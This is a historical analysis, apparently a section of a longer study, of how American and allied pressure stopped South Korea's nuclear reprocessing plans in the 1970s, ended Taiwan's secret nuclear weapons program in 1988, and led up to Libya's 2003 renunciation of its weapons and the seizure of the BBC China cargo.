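In private, France was unexpectedly easy to persuade. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a senior French nuclear official, told American diplomats that there was little money in reprocessing sales and that France would not object if South Korea cancelled, provided the plant's builder recovered its termination costs. But President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing did not want to break the contract himself. The atomic energy commission and the Gaullists in his government favoured nuclear exports, and Choi and Lee report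 that he delayed his approval and asked President Gerald Ford to make Seoul withdraw. He also wanted American help with ballistic missiles and an advanced computer.

After India's test, Canada dropped the NRX sale and demanded a say over any reprocessing of fuel from the CANDU. Park's government ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the spring of 1975, largely to secure the CANDU. In July the Canadian ambassador warned that the CANDU sale could collapse if South Korea did not explain the French plant adequately. In *U.S. Embassy Seoul telegram 5016*, Sneider told Washington that the United States could press for the French plant's cancellation now that the Canadians were "in front running".

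Kissinger hesitated. Two of his National Security Council staff, Jan Lodal and David Elliott, warned him that even if the United States stopped the plant, South Korea's basic reasons for wanting a weapon would remain. Some State Department officials wondered whether he feared putting too much pressure on an already anxious ally. In August he authorized an approach to Seoul, after France and Canada had accepted the American position and South Korea had agreed that the United States could veto reprocessing of American-supplied fuel.

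### Seoul's refusals

The first threats concerned reactor finance. Lodal and Elliott's *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing* proposed warning South Korea that the plant could jeopardise an American Export-Import Bank loan for Kori-2, the country's second American-built power reactor. It also proposed offering American support for a regional reprocessing plant. Congress had made the threat credible by treating cancellation of the South Korean plant as a condition for the loan.

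On 8 September 1975 Acting Foreign Minister Lho Shin-yong refused to cancel the plant. He said it was for study only, that cancelling would damage South Korea's credibility with France, and that Japan was doing the same thing without having ratified the treaty. Other South Korean officials repeatedly made the comparison with Japan, and Sneider reported that it clearly rankled. American officials replied that Japan had a much larger nuclear power program and did not face North Korean troops across a demilitarised zone. They also rejected the argument that inspections made the plant safe. One told a South Korean visitor that the concern was a plutonium facility "physically present" in the country, however well the inspections worked, which means the United States was trying to prevent latency as well as a bomb.

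Sneider was reluctant to take the dispute to Park. In a cable sent before the final reply, he told Washington he would rather wait for the expected refusal and then explore a compromise than force a major confrontation. The refusal came on 23 October. U.S. Embassy Seoul's *ROKG Rejects Our Representations on Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975) quotes Lho as calling it impossible to cancel the contract "at this stage".

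Kissinger's advisers detected an "element of bluff" and recommended more pressure. A memo in the National Security Archive's collection proposed warning Seoul that, if it went ahead, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2, and that wider nuclear cooperation could suffer. The memo also included the option of a moratorium, which would let Park back down without embarrassment. On 2 December, while travelling in China with Ford, Kissinger chose the tougher course.

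### The cancellation of January 1976

Between 10 and 12 December a senior South Korean nuclear official asked SGN's representative in Japan why the project was late, and learned that Giscard was withholding authorisation because he suspected a military purpose. South Korea gave France further assurances, without success. This is good evidence that Seoul was still trying to save the contract in mid-December, months after the Americans had first threatened the loan.

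By 14 January the government was looking for a way out of the French contract. *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976) gives Sneider's account of his conversation that day with Deputy Prime Minister Nam. Nam said the government had come a long way towards reversing its position, but asked for more time and assurances of American help. According to a clearer copy released through the National Security Archive, his main worry was Canada. The Canadian agreement had to be signed by 26 January, and an American delegation would not arrive until 22 January. Sneider replied that promptly cancelling the French contract was the simplest solution, because it would open the way to American cooperation and remove the difficulty with Canada.

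South Korea gave way before the end of the month and signed an agreement assuring Canada that "it is not pursuing acquisition of the reprocessing facility". The CANDU sale went ahead the next day, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Kissinger later agreed with Canada's foreign minister, Allan MacEachen, that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow".

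The suppliers gave up little. France lost the sale of a plant that Goldschmidt had considered a poor source of income, and Giscard improved his chances of getting American technical help. Canada gave up the research reactor sale but kept the far larger power reactor sale. The United States had risked losing a reactor export, but only if Seoul continued to refuse.

South Korea received less than it had hoped for. While Park was deciding, the State Department offered to consult promptly after a cancellation and to help explore a commercial plant for making reactor fuel, which does not require reprocessing. American and South Korean nuclear officials held talks in February and June 1976. But Choi and Lee find no later talks on revising the two countries' nuclear cooperation agreement, which South Korea had wanted to loosen.

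### What stopped in 1976 and what continued

Project 890 continued for eleven months after the French plant was cancelled. In mid-1976 the missile team was still testing reduced-scale rocket motors. Park suspended the project that December.

By then, according to Hayes and Moon, American warnings had become much harsher. Senior officials had told their South Korean counterparts that the program threatened the alliance, and the American military had delivered a threat to cut off support for nuclear power. The CIA also gave as reasons the project's poor performance and South Korea's lack of an immediate need for a bomb.

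Hayes and Moon give more weight to American reassurance. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger met Park in August 1975, and they agreed that their countries' forces could repel a North Korean attack without nuclear weapons. A year later, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the demilitarised zone, the United States sent warships and bombers to the area while troops cut down the tree at the centre of the dispute. The display impressed Park. But he suspended Project 890 a month after Jimmy Carter's election, which had renewed Park's fear of an American withdrawal, so reassurance was probably not the only reason.

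In June 1978 the CIA found no evidence of current nuclear weapon design, of attempts to acquire enrichment or reprocessing, or of any stockpile of bomb material. Its analysts did find that other work had survived:

| Activity | Position in June 1978 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear warhead team | Moved to work on conventional high explosives |
| Missile team | Back at work since September 1977; test flights since April 1978 |
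| Chemical warhead team | Moved to research described as non-offensive |
| Reprocessing specialists | Limited to testing used fuel rods, without separating plutonium |

The explosives work was the most ambiguous. An implosion bomb uses precisely shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once, and the CIA considered this explosive system the hardest part of the weapon to develop. South Korea had acquired some of the specialised cameras and X-ray equipment needed to test one. It had also bought lasers that suggested the start of a small effort to enrich uranium. The CIA judged that South Korean leaders tolerated the research because it kept the nuclear option open without committing them to use it. In 1978 the bomb program was dormant, but it was too early to call it abandoned.

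### Carter's withdrawal plan, Park's death and Chun

Within a week of taking office in January 1977, Carter ordered a plan to remove American nuclear weapons from South Korea. He also intended to withdraw the remaining ground combat division. That spring, South Korean officials and newspapers began to openly discuss a South Korean bomb. The CIA thought this was partly meant to make Carter reconsider. In September the Agency for Defense Development received permission to resume missile work.

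History News Network's *Carter documents show how the US reacted* describes how Carter's own officials resisted the withdrawal. He suspended it in 1979, after only about 1,500 troops had left. By then the United States and South Korea had created a Combined Forces Command, which made it much more likely that American forces would fight from the first day of a war.

The head of South Korea's intelligence agency assassinated Park on 26 October 1979. Some South Koreans suspected that the CIA had arranged the killing to stop the nuclear weapons program. Hayes and Moon point out that the CIA's fairly relaxed assessment in 1978 fits poorly with that theory.

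General Chun Doo-hwan took power violently, staging a coup in December 1979 and consolidating his rule in 1980, and he badly wanted recognition from the incoming Reagan administration. According to Hayes and Moon, he shrank the atomic energy research institute in 1981, removed the word "atomic" from its name, and scrapped what was left of the weapons and missile programs. Han (2020), in *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*, dates the closure of the weapons institutes to 1982. Counting from either date, the weapons program passes the ten-year test for abandonment, although some scientists later carried out small undeclared experiments.

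### Three explanations against the order of events

Choi and Lee conclude that South Korea gave up once it became clear that France would not deliver. This is persuasive for the January cancellation, because Seoul had resisted American threats while it still expected French approval. But France's delay, Canada's deadline and Kissinger's decision to press harder all came within about two months, so the timing does not show how much each contributed. The loss of the plant alone cannot explain why Park suspended the wider project eleven months later, though it may have made that decision easier by leaving the warhead designers with no plutonium to plan for.

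American leverage fits the December suspension better, because the warnings had by then moved from reactor loans to the alliance. It also helps explain why missile work revived in 1977, when Carter's plan made the alliance worth less to Park. That year is the most useful test of the controls. Park had more reason to want a bomb and the United States had less leverage over him, yet the CIA found no renewed weapon design. The United States had blocked South Korea from getting a reprocessing plant abroad, and both American and Canadian fuel carried restrictions. Restarting the nuclear work would have risked a rupture with little prospect of a bomb for years, so the loss of the French plant may have mattered more in 1977 than in 1976.

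Park made both decisions of 1976, so a change of ruler cannot explain them. It does explain the final closures under Chun, although he wanted to win American support, so American leverage still mattered. On the faster estimate of 1974, South Korea could have had a weapon by 1980, when Chun was consolidating power. If the French plant had gone ahead on schedule, he might have inherited a nearly finished bomb program, which would have been much harder to scrap.

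It is unclear from the surviving records how Park weighed these pressures. Burr notes that South Korean records of Park's nuclear decisions may not exist and that nobody is sure what happened to his papers after the assassination. Some records may never have been written. The CIA reported in 1978 that no one in Park's government had produced a written study of the case for and against nuclear weapons. Kim Chul, who led the reprocessing project, kept its only known blueprints on a shelf in his study, according to Time's *Radioactive Slips*.

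Accounts also differ on Park's advisers. The CIA described O Won-chol, his secretary for heavy industry, as one of several officials who turned against the weapons work in late 1975 because it endangered the alliance. The scholar Sung Gul Hong portrays O as helping to direct the work and hide it from the Americans. The CIA's account would mean that foreign pressure had created opponents of the bomb inside the Blue House, while Hong's would mean that Park's closest aides were still looking for ways around that pressure.

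## Taiwan's nuclear and missile programs

Taiwan's government worked towards a nuclear weapon, with interruptions, from the mid-1960s until 1988. Taiwan, like South Korea, depended on American protection, and the United States blocked both from buying reprocessing plants. But Taiwan's leaders promised in 1976, 1977 and 1978 to stop, and then began a secret reprocessing plant in the 1980s. The program ended after a senior nuclear engineer defected to the United States and the government closed the reactor that the whole effort depended on.

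### From China's first test to a Canadian reactor

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Chiang Kai-shek, whose Kuomintang government had retreated to Taiwan after losing the Chinese civil war, had reason to fear that a nuclear-armed China could deter the United States from defending him. Farley (2019), in *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*, sees this fear as the program's main motive.

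In June 1966, Hsu Cho-yun, a history professor with good contacts in Taiwan's security bureaucracy, told the American embassy that Chiang himself was driving a weapons project at the military's Chungshan research institute (Burr, 1999, *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976*). The vice minister of defence thought the project "impractical", but Chiang insisted on it.

In 1967 the defence ministry proposed the Hsinchu Program, which consisted of a heavy water reactor, a plant to make the heavy water and a plant to separate plutonium. The ministry planned to spend $12 million a year for twelve years, a budget based mostly on figures from the German company Siemens. Chiang asked Wu Ta-you, a physicist he had called back from the United States to advise him on science, to review the plan. Wu's *A Footnote to the History of Our Country's "Nuclear Energy" Policies* (1988)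 reprints his report and explains how he came to write it.

Wu thought the ministry had underestimated the cost, at a time when Taiwan held only a few tens of millions of dollars in foreign exchange. He also argued that training engineers at the contractors' plants would teach them to run the equipment but leave Taiwan without scientists who could develop the technology. He thought a plutonium plant run by an institute that also built rockets would make other countries suspicious. In a note added in 1988, he wrote that Taiwan was too small to survive a nuclear exchange and that having the bomb would make a Chinese attack more likely.

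Chiang accepted Wu's report that August. The State Department had decided in March not to block the Siemens reactor as long as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could inspect it, so Wu probably did more than supplier controls to stop the Hsinchu Program. But he had recommended building only the reactor and returning to the other two plants later. In 1969 the government ordered a 40-megawatt research reactor from Canada for the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER). Wu had wanted civilians in charge, and by 1973 he had learned that people at the Chungshan institute were calling him a national traitor. That year the American embassy reported that an admiral at Chungshan directly controlled the reactor, which had no proper research program.

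### How the reactor and a small laboratory could lead to a bomb

The Taiwan Research Reactor started up in 1973. It was an NRX, the natural-uranium type that South Korea later tried to buy from Canada. INER had a fuel plant that could make twice as much fuel as the reactor needed. The reactor's operators could also remove fuel fairly soon, before the less useful forms of plutonium built up.

A reactor of this kind makes a little under one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. Running at 40 megawatts for 300 days a year, it would make roughly 10 kg annually. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. American intelligence estimated in 1972 that the reactor could produce enough for two weapons a year. State Department scientists estimated more cautiously in 1973 that a year at full capacity would yield enough for one test weapon.

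The plutonium would stay in the used fuel until someone reprocessed it. INER was building a "hot lab", a shielded laboratory where technicians could separate small amounts. The American embassy thought the lab could produce a few grams a year, while Victor Cheng, a senior official of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council, said about 300 grams. Even at Cheng's rate, separating 6 kg would have taken 20 years. The lab was useful for training chemists and supplying material for experiments, but Taiwan needed a much larger plant to make bombs.

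Taiwan also wanted to turn plutonium into metal, the form mainly used in weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) notes that plutonium metal has few civil uses, so work on the metal is stronger evidence of a weapons purpose than the reactor is.

### Blocked purchases and repeated promises

In 1969 the Nixon administration vetoed the sale of an American reprocessing facility to Taiwan. Taiwan also approached France without success, possibly because of the price or Chinese pressure. It then turned to the West German firm UHDE for a plant that, by one report, could process 50 tonnes of fuel a year. The United States protested to the Taiwanese and West German governments, and UHDE withdrew in February 1973 under pressure from the West German foreign ministry. A day after the American embassy in Bonn reported the withdrawal,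 Taiwan's foreign minister, Shen Chang-huan, said his government had decided against buying the plant.

By October Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies. According to Burr (2007) in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, American officials then visited the island and warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk, and Shen told them Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea. In the summer of 1976, American officials found what they considered conclusive evidence that INER was secretly seeking reprocessing technology again.

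That September the United States delivered a formal diplomatic protest. Taiwan replied that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, who had taken over from his father Chiang Kai-shek, also gave the American ambassador, Leonard Unger, his personal assurance. Within four months the State Department learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology.

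Early in 1977 an inspector, probably from the IAEA, reported finding an exit port in the reactor's fuel pond that the agency was not monitoring. Someone could have used it to remove fuel rods secretly, although inspectors found no evidence that anyone had. In March the new Carter administration demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, hand over its plutonium, and end all work leading to reprocessing, enrichment or heavy water production. The State Department drafted the reply it wanted from Chiang (Burr 2007, *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case*). Chiang gave in that April, and INER closed the hot lab.

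But the United States was willing to let the reactor restart. The State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977) proposed up to two more years of operation on natural uranium while engineers studied a safer fuel. Taiwan would eventually ship the used fuel to a site chosen by the United States, though the proposal set no date. Until then, the IAEA would seal the fuel in dry storage on the island, leaving no more than a quarter of a reactor core, about 50 fuel elements, in the cooling pond.

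In the summer of 1978 American inspectors became concerned about research on laser isotope separation, which enriches uranium with finely tuned lasers. They also suspected a secret enrichment program at the Chungshan institute. The State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978) contains a letter from Secretary of State Cyrus Vance warning that the United States would consider ending nuclear exports if there were another such case. The threat was serious because American companies supplied most of the fuel for Taiwan's power reactors. Vance accepted that Taiwan had not deliberately broken the secret agreement of 1977, since its scientists might not have known that it covered laser work. But the ambassador was instructed to complain that INER had still not converted its plutonium metal laboratory after 15 months.

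Chiang, by then president, told Unger that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Within a week, Chiang replied to Vance that his government had "no intention whatsoever to develop nuclear weapons". State Department intelligence analysts found the answer highly reassuring. Four months later, as the United States moved its embassy to Beijing and prepared to end its defence treaty with Taiwan, a senior official argued at a defence symposium that Taiwan needed nuclear weapons. "We need not keep the promise strictly and suffer", he said. Others at the symposium strongly disagreed.

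### Secret work in the 1980s

An American team found nothing suspicious in May 1979. But the 1977 agreement had halted the weapons work only temporarily, according to *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, the Institute for Science and International Security's summary of a 2018 book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker. Scientists went on to simulate nuclear explosions on computers and test high explosives. Neither required plutonium, so inspectors who monitored only nuclear material had little chance of finding the work.

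In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, the chief of the general staff, ordered INER to develop the ability to produce nuclear weapons in three to six months, because the military thought it could hold out for only about that long against a Chinese attack. Hau was asking for latency, the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly without having built one. Meeting his deadline required separated plutonium, or at least a plant ready to separate it. Taiwan secretly began building a fairly large separation plant, in 1987 according to Burr.

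Taiwan planned to deliver the bomb by aircraft. Lo and Chung, in *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, report that engineers meant to fit a small weapon inside an auxiliary fuel tank carried by the Indigenous Defense Fighter, a jet Taiwan was then developing. Albright and Stricker point out that the United States had unintentionally helped with this weapon by helping to develop the fighter.

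### The ballistic missiles

Taiwan also developed missiles, although much less is public about how that work ended. Government papers declassified in 2017 describe a 1970s plan for Taiwan to build its own missiles. According to *Declassified archives show Taiwan's missile project in the '70s*, the plan was meant to defend Taiwan and its outlying islands against Chinese aircraft and warships. In the 1980s the Chungshan institute worked on medium-range ballistic missiles that could have struck the mainland.

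Albright and Stricker credit the United States with preventing Taiwan from building ballistic missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon to China. American pressure probably mattered, since Taiwan's missile builders relied on foreign components. But they do not explain in their summary how the United States stopped the work, so it is unclear whether a refused sale, a diplomatic threat or a technical failure was decisive.

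Hau gave a reason unrelated to Washington for not building longer-range missiles. In January 2000, reporters asked him about Vice President Lien Chan's proposal for a long-range missile. He replied that the Chungshan institute could build the propulsion for a range of thousands of kilometres, but that the missile would not be cost-effective without a nuclear warhead (Taipei Times, 2000). If military planners had thought the same in the 1980s, losing the bomb would have removed much of the case for the missile. Lien's proposal also suggests that Taiwan had shelved long-range missiles without permanently ruling them out, so its missile work is a weaker example of abandonment than its nuclear program.

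### Chang Hsien-yi and the shutdown of 1988

Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director, had worked on the weapons program since the 1960s and led the development of its computer codes for simulating explosions. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* gives Chang's account of his recruitment by the CIA. He turned down an approach while studying in the United States around 1970, but agreed to talk during a visit in 1980 and became a regular informant in 1984. Every few months he met a case officer at safe houses around Taipei to answer questions about INER's projects. The CIA also asked him to photograph documents.

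Chang says he feared a Taiwanese bomb would provoke war with China, and that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster strengthened his belief that the program had to stop. According to Albright and Stricker, he was not an American source in the 1970s, so the United States must have had at least one other informant.

The CIA took Chang and his family out of Taiwan in January 1988. Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, and Vice President Lee Teng-hui succeeded him. Albright and Stricker write that the Reagan administration had already decided to act because Chiang was dying and Taiwan was moving from martial law towards democracy. The administration feared that Hau would try to seize power and order the production of nuclear weapons.

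American officials then visited INER and found a hot cell facility, a shielded plant for handling highly radioactive material. They insisted that Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the research reactor. The Reagan administration also had Lee sign another commitment not to research nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that by late March Taiwan had stopped building the plutonium plant and closed the reactor. Fifty trucks filled the plant with concrete to make it unusable, using most of what the island produced in a day.

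Taiwan also gave up the reactor's heavy water. Most of the work was done within a year, although removing the great majority of the used fuel took a few years. The reactor never reopened, and the end of the weapons program easily meets the ten-year test for abandonment.

### How close Taiwan came

| Date | Who made the judgment | Taiwan's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | US intelligence agencies | Unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978 |
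| 1974 | CIA | Able to make a nuclear device in "five years or so" |
| 1978 | State Department intelligence | No evidence of a weapons development program |
| 1988 | US officials visiting INER | No plutonium separated |
| 2000 | Hau Pei-tsun | Had long been able to produce nuclear weapons |

Hau based his claim on successful computer simulations. A good simulation can give designers confidence in a weapon, but building it still requires plutonium. Burr mentions another claim, by a senior military official, that Taiwan had achieved a controlled nuclear reaction by about 1988. That is weak evidence of progress toward a weapon, because every working reactor does the same.

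Taiwan probably could not yet have met Hau's target of three to six months, because it still had to finish the reprocessing plant, extract plutonium from the used fuel and turn it into metal. Cheung writes that proliferation experts consider the program to have been near completion, which may be true of the design. The CIA's 1974 forecast implied a possible device by about 1979. Taiwan had a working reactor for most of this period, and the lack of a reprocessing plant best explains why it had no bomb material nearly a decade later.

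### Why the pressure held after 1988

In the 1970s the United States could already threaten to withdraw its protection from Taiwan and cut off the island's reactor fuel. It had less protection to withdraw after it ended the defence treaty, yet its pressure in 1988 had a more lasting effect. Three things had changed: American intelligence was better, Taiwan gave up the reactor and its fuel, and Chiang was dead.

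Better intelligence made the confrontation easier. In the 1970s Taiwan could present suspicious work as civilian research, and American officials found this hard to disprove. Albright told Cheung that Chang gave Washington evidence Taiwan could not deny. But in 1976 the United States also had evidence it considered conclusive, and Taiwan broke its promise within months. After Chang fled, the CIA no longer had him inside INER. His information explains how the United States uncovered the plan much better than it explains why Taiwan did not start again.

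Removing the reactor and the fuel did more to prevent a restart than the agreements of the 1970s, under which Taiwan closed the hot lab but kept the reactor and continued to make used fuel. Under those agreements, Taiwan needed only a new reprocessing plant to resume work toward a bomb. After 1988 a new plant would soon have had no suitable fuel to process, so Taiwan would also have needed to build or buy another reactor. That would have been slow, expensive and difficult to hide from the United States, which already knew where to look.

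Lee's succession probably helped. He had made none of the earlier promises and had less to lose by ending a program he had not started. But not everyone who had wanted the bomb lost influence under him. Hau, who had ordered the push for a rapid nuclear capability, later served as his premier, and the program still did not resume.

Taiwan's conflict with China was also still unresolved when its leaders gave up the program, so they were still under threat. Albright and Stricker conclude that American pressure can work even when a government's security fears persist. Burr is more cautious, pointing out that American pressure in the 1970s had "incomplete success" even against an ally that depended on the United States, and that few other governments would be as vulnerable to it.

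Taiwan's access to nuclear material and its president both changed within months in 1988, so the evidence cannot cleanly separate their effects. Removing the reactor and the fuel probably did more to keep the program closed, while Chiang's death made it easier to get Lee to agree. The pressure of the 1970s also helped by keeping Taiwan from getting a large reprocessing plant, so Lee was giving up an unfinished project rather than a stock of weapons.

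### Whether Chang saved Taiwan or betrayed it

Taiwan's arrest warrant for Chang expired in 2000, but he has never returned. He told Cheung that he had acted for the good of Taiwan's people and that there was "no betrayal at all".

Albright and Stricker call Chang a patriot and want Taiwan's government to recognize his heroism. Albright argues that the bomb would have made a Chinese attack more likely and could have led Washington to reduce its military support. Deng Xiaoping, who came to power in China in 1978, had warned that China would respond with force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons. Hau's plan therefore seems particularly risky. If China had discovered the preparations, it might have attacked before the first weapon was ready, and Taiwan's military did not expect to hold out more than six months.

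Alexander Huang, who teaches strategic studies at Tamkang University, calls Chang a traitor because nuclear weapons could have helped Taiwan bargain with Beijing. Others blame the United States at least as much. Ian Easton, writing in the Taipei Times (2019), argues that Washington used its power over Taiwan to strip it of strategic weapons while China was arming itself. Farley opposes the spread of nuclear weapons but accepts that a Taiwanese bomb might have made war less likely. He notes that ending the program kept Taiwan dependent on American protection, which he considered somewhat uncertain by 2019.

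Su Tzu-yun, of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, thinks losing the nuclear program has not greatly weakened the island. He told Cheung that the government had imagined using small nuclear weapons against a Chinese landing force, and that precision missiles can now do that job. This is a better reply to the argument that the bomb would have helped defeat an invasion than to the argument that it would have deterred one. Whether Chang made Taiwan safer depends mainly on whether China would have attacked before the bomb was ready, and his critics say less about that than his defenders do.

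## Libya's 2003 renunciation and the seizure of the BBC China cargo

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range ballistic missiles. Muammar Gaddafi had wanted a nuclear weapon since 1970, the year after he took power in a coup. Unlike South Korea and Taiwan, Libya had no American alliance to lose, and the United States had bombed it in 1986. It had also made little progress in more than thirty years of effort. Eleven weeks before the announcement, Western governments diverted a cargo ship, the BBC China, and removed centrifuge parts bound for Tripoli. American officials have disagreed in public about how much the seizure changed Gaddafi's mind.

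### Refused sales and idle equipment

Gaddafi first tried to buy a finished bomb. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on how the United States and Britain pressed Libya to disarm, lists approaches to China in 1970, Pakistan in 1977 and India in 1978. None agreed to sell. During the 1970s Libya also gave Pakistan's nuclear program between $100 million and $500 million for "full access" to it, but seems to have received only training for some of its staff.

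Libya had slightly more success in buying the means to make a bomb. The United States refused to sell it a reactor in 1975, France cancelled a prospective deal in 1976, and China refused in 1978. The Soviet Union supplied a 10-megawatt research reactor at Tajura, near Tripoli, on condition that Libya ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1986 the Soviets dropped plans to sell a much larger power reactor, partly because Mikhail Gorbachev worried that Libya wanted weapons. American pressure stopped Argentina from selling Libya a hot cell facility for separating plutonium, and stopped a Belgian firm from helping with a plant to convert uranium.

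Even when a sale went through, Libya often could not use what it had bought. A Japanese company's conversion plant began to arrive in 1986, in modules and without assembly instructions, and Libya did not put it together until 1998. IAEA experts who came to advise on the civilian program found equipment idle for lack of trained people. From the early 1980s until 1992, a foreign specialist helped Libyan technicians try to develop a centrifuge, but they never got one to work. The refusals cost Libya time, but with so few engineers, it might not have gone much faster even if everyone had been willing to sell.

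### Khan's complete plant

A. Q. Khan first built his supplier network to equip Pakistan's centrifuge program. In January 1984 he offered centrifuges to a senior Libyan official. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) repeats Libya's account that it declined because it lacked the people and industry to use the centrifuges. *They Will Laugh at Us* instead reports that Khan turned Libya down, for much the same reason.

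Talks resumed in 1989, and in January 1991 Libya received some drawings and components. The following year the UN Security Council imposed an arms and air travel embargo on Libya for the bombing of two airliners, one of them over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya told the IAEA that this embargo was the main reason it could not carry out the deal. Much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in Dubai, and it did not go back to Khan until 1995. If Libya's account is right, an embargo imposed in response to terrorism delayed its centrifuge program by roughly three years.

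In 1997 Khan's network delivered to Libya 20 complete centrifuges of an old European design, which the IAEA calls the L-1, and parts for another 200. In September 2000 it sent two machines of a more advanced type, the L-2. Libya then ordered 5,000 L-2 centrifuges and later raised the order to 10,000. Daniel Salisbury estimates in RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) that Khan would have had to make or buy about a million parts to fill the order. Khan's associates took over a factory in Malaysia to machine many of them.

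The network also sold Libya uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. In late 2001 or early 2002, it gave Libya documents for making a nuclear weapon. Hart and Kile, in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*, cite press reports that the design came from a bomb that China tested in 1966 and was compact enough to fit on a missile.

### What the inspectors found

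After the renunciation, IAEA inspectors could compare Libya's orders with what had actually arrived.

| Item | What Libya had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 centrifuges | 20 complete machines and most parts for 200 more | Rotors and magnets for the 200 |
| L-2 centrifuges | Two test machines and many thousands of parts | Every rotating part for the 10,000 on order |
| Uranium hexafluoride | About 2 tonnes | The rest of a planned 20 tonnes |
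| Conversion plant | Modules that it had tested without uranium | The equipment for making uranium hexafluoride |
| Weapon design | Drawings and manufacturing notes | Any sign of work based on them |

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) reports that the L-2 parts inspectors examined in January 2004 were still in unopened boxes, and they were useless without rotors. Libya had begun to install its L-1 machines in linked groups of 9, 19 and 64, but in April 2002 it moved the equipment for security reasons before any group was complete. Hart and Kile say that Libya did complete the group of nine. Libya said it had never fed uranium into the machines, and the IAEA found nothing to contradict this.

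Libya did not have enough uranium hexafluoride for a bomb either. Its two tonnes of natural uranium hexafluoride contained a little under 10 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA uses 25 kg as its rough measure of what a first weapon requires. Libya had also stored 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger, enough for many bombs, but it could not convert the concentrate into hexafluoride and would have had to go back to Khan for more of the gas.

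Libyan officials told the IAEA that they had never checked whether the weapon documents were credible. Inspectors found this surprising, given how much Libya was spending on enrichment. But they saw no sign of weapon development, and by 2008 they had concluded that Libya could not design or make weapon components.

Dealing with Khan spared Libya from finding its own suppliers in the 13 countries the equipment came from, but it also left the program dependent on his schedule, workmanship and secrecy. Some of his goods were so poor that he had to replace them. He could also charge what he liked. George Tenet, then the CIA director, recalled that when the Americans put Khan's price at $100 million, the Libyans replied that they had thought it was $200 million.

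The loss of secrecy was worse. By 2003 Western intelligence services had informants inside Khan's network. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* (2011) describes a covert operation, involving a family of Swiss engineers named Tinner, that supplied damaged equipment to Libya and Iran to slow their nuclear programs. Anyone who had penetrated the network could see most of Libya's enrichment program, whereas a buyer with many unconnected suppliers might have had one exposed and kept the rest hidden.

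Some Libyan leaders nevertheless thought the program was doing well. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the program's last director both estimated that it had been five years from a weapon. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, calls this "clearly unrealistic" in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. But if Gaddafi believed the estimate, he thought he was giving up a bomb he could have had by about 2008.

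### From Lockerbie to the December announcement

Libya settled its dispute over Lockerbie before it gave up its weapons. In April 1999 it handed over two suspects for trial before a Scottish court. The Security Council then suspended its sanctions, but the United States kept its own. In October 2001 an American diplomat, William Burns, met Musa Kusa, Libya's intelligence chief, to discuss Lockerbie and disarmament together. Kusa was noncommittal, according to Washington Monthly. In August 2003 Libya formally accepted responsibility for the attack and promised compensation of $2.7 billion. The Security Council lifted its sanctions permanently on 12 September.

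By then Libya had been in secret talks about its weapons for six months. In March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Kusa and Saif al-Islam told the British intelligence service MI6 that they wanted to "clear the air", and asked it to involve the Americans. The dates below come mainly from *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey 2017). Tobey, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, interviewed nine former officials for the study.

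| Date in 2003 | Event | What Libya conceded |
|---|---|---|
| March | Approach to Britain | Willingness to discuss its weapons |
| Mid-April | First meeting with the CIA and MI6 | That it had broken arms control treaties |
| Early September | Gaddafi meets the negotiators | Possible "visits" by experts, with no date |
| 3 or 4 October | The BBC China stops at Taranto, Italy | |
| 7 October | A British officer shows Libyan officials evidence of the centrifuge purchases | An expert visit from 19 to 29 October |
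| Late November | The negotiators present more evidence | |
| 1–12 December | Second expert visit | The nuclear weapons program, the weapon design and 25 tons of mustard agent |
| 16–19 December | Talks in London, then a call from Tony Blair | A public renunciation |

The Libyans wanted a sign of good faith before disarming. President George W. Bush told Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer leading the American side, to offer nothing until the United States could verify that the programs were gone. In September Gaddafi received Kappes in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. He shouted for almost fifteen minutes, then calmed down and said he wanted to "clean the file". He became angry again when Kappes raised inspections.

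In late August, the CIA and MI6 had received a tip that Khan's Malaysian factory was sending equipment to Tripoli, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005). The BBC China picked up the cargo in Dubai. German officials contacted the ship's German owner, and a US Navy vessel escorted the ship to Taranto. There, the authorities removed five containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts, which the shipping documents described as "used machine parts".

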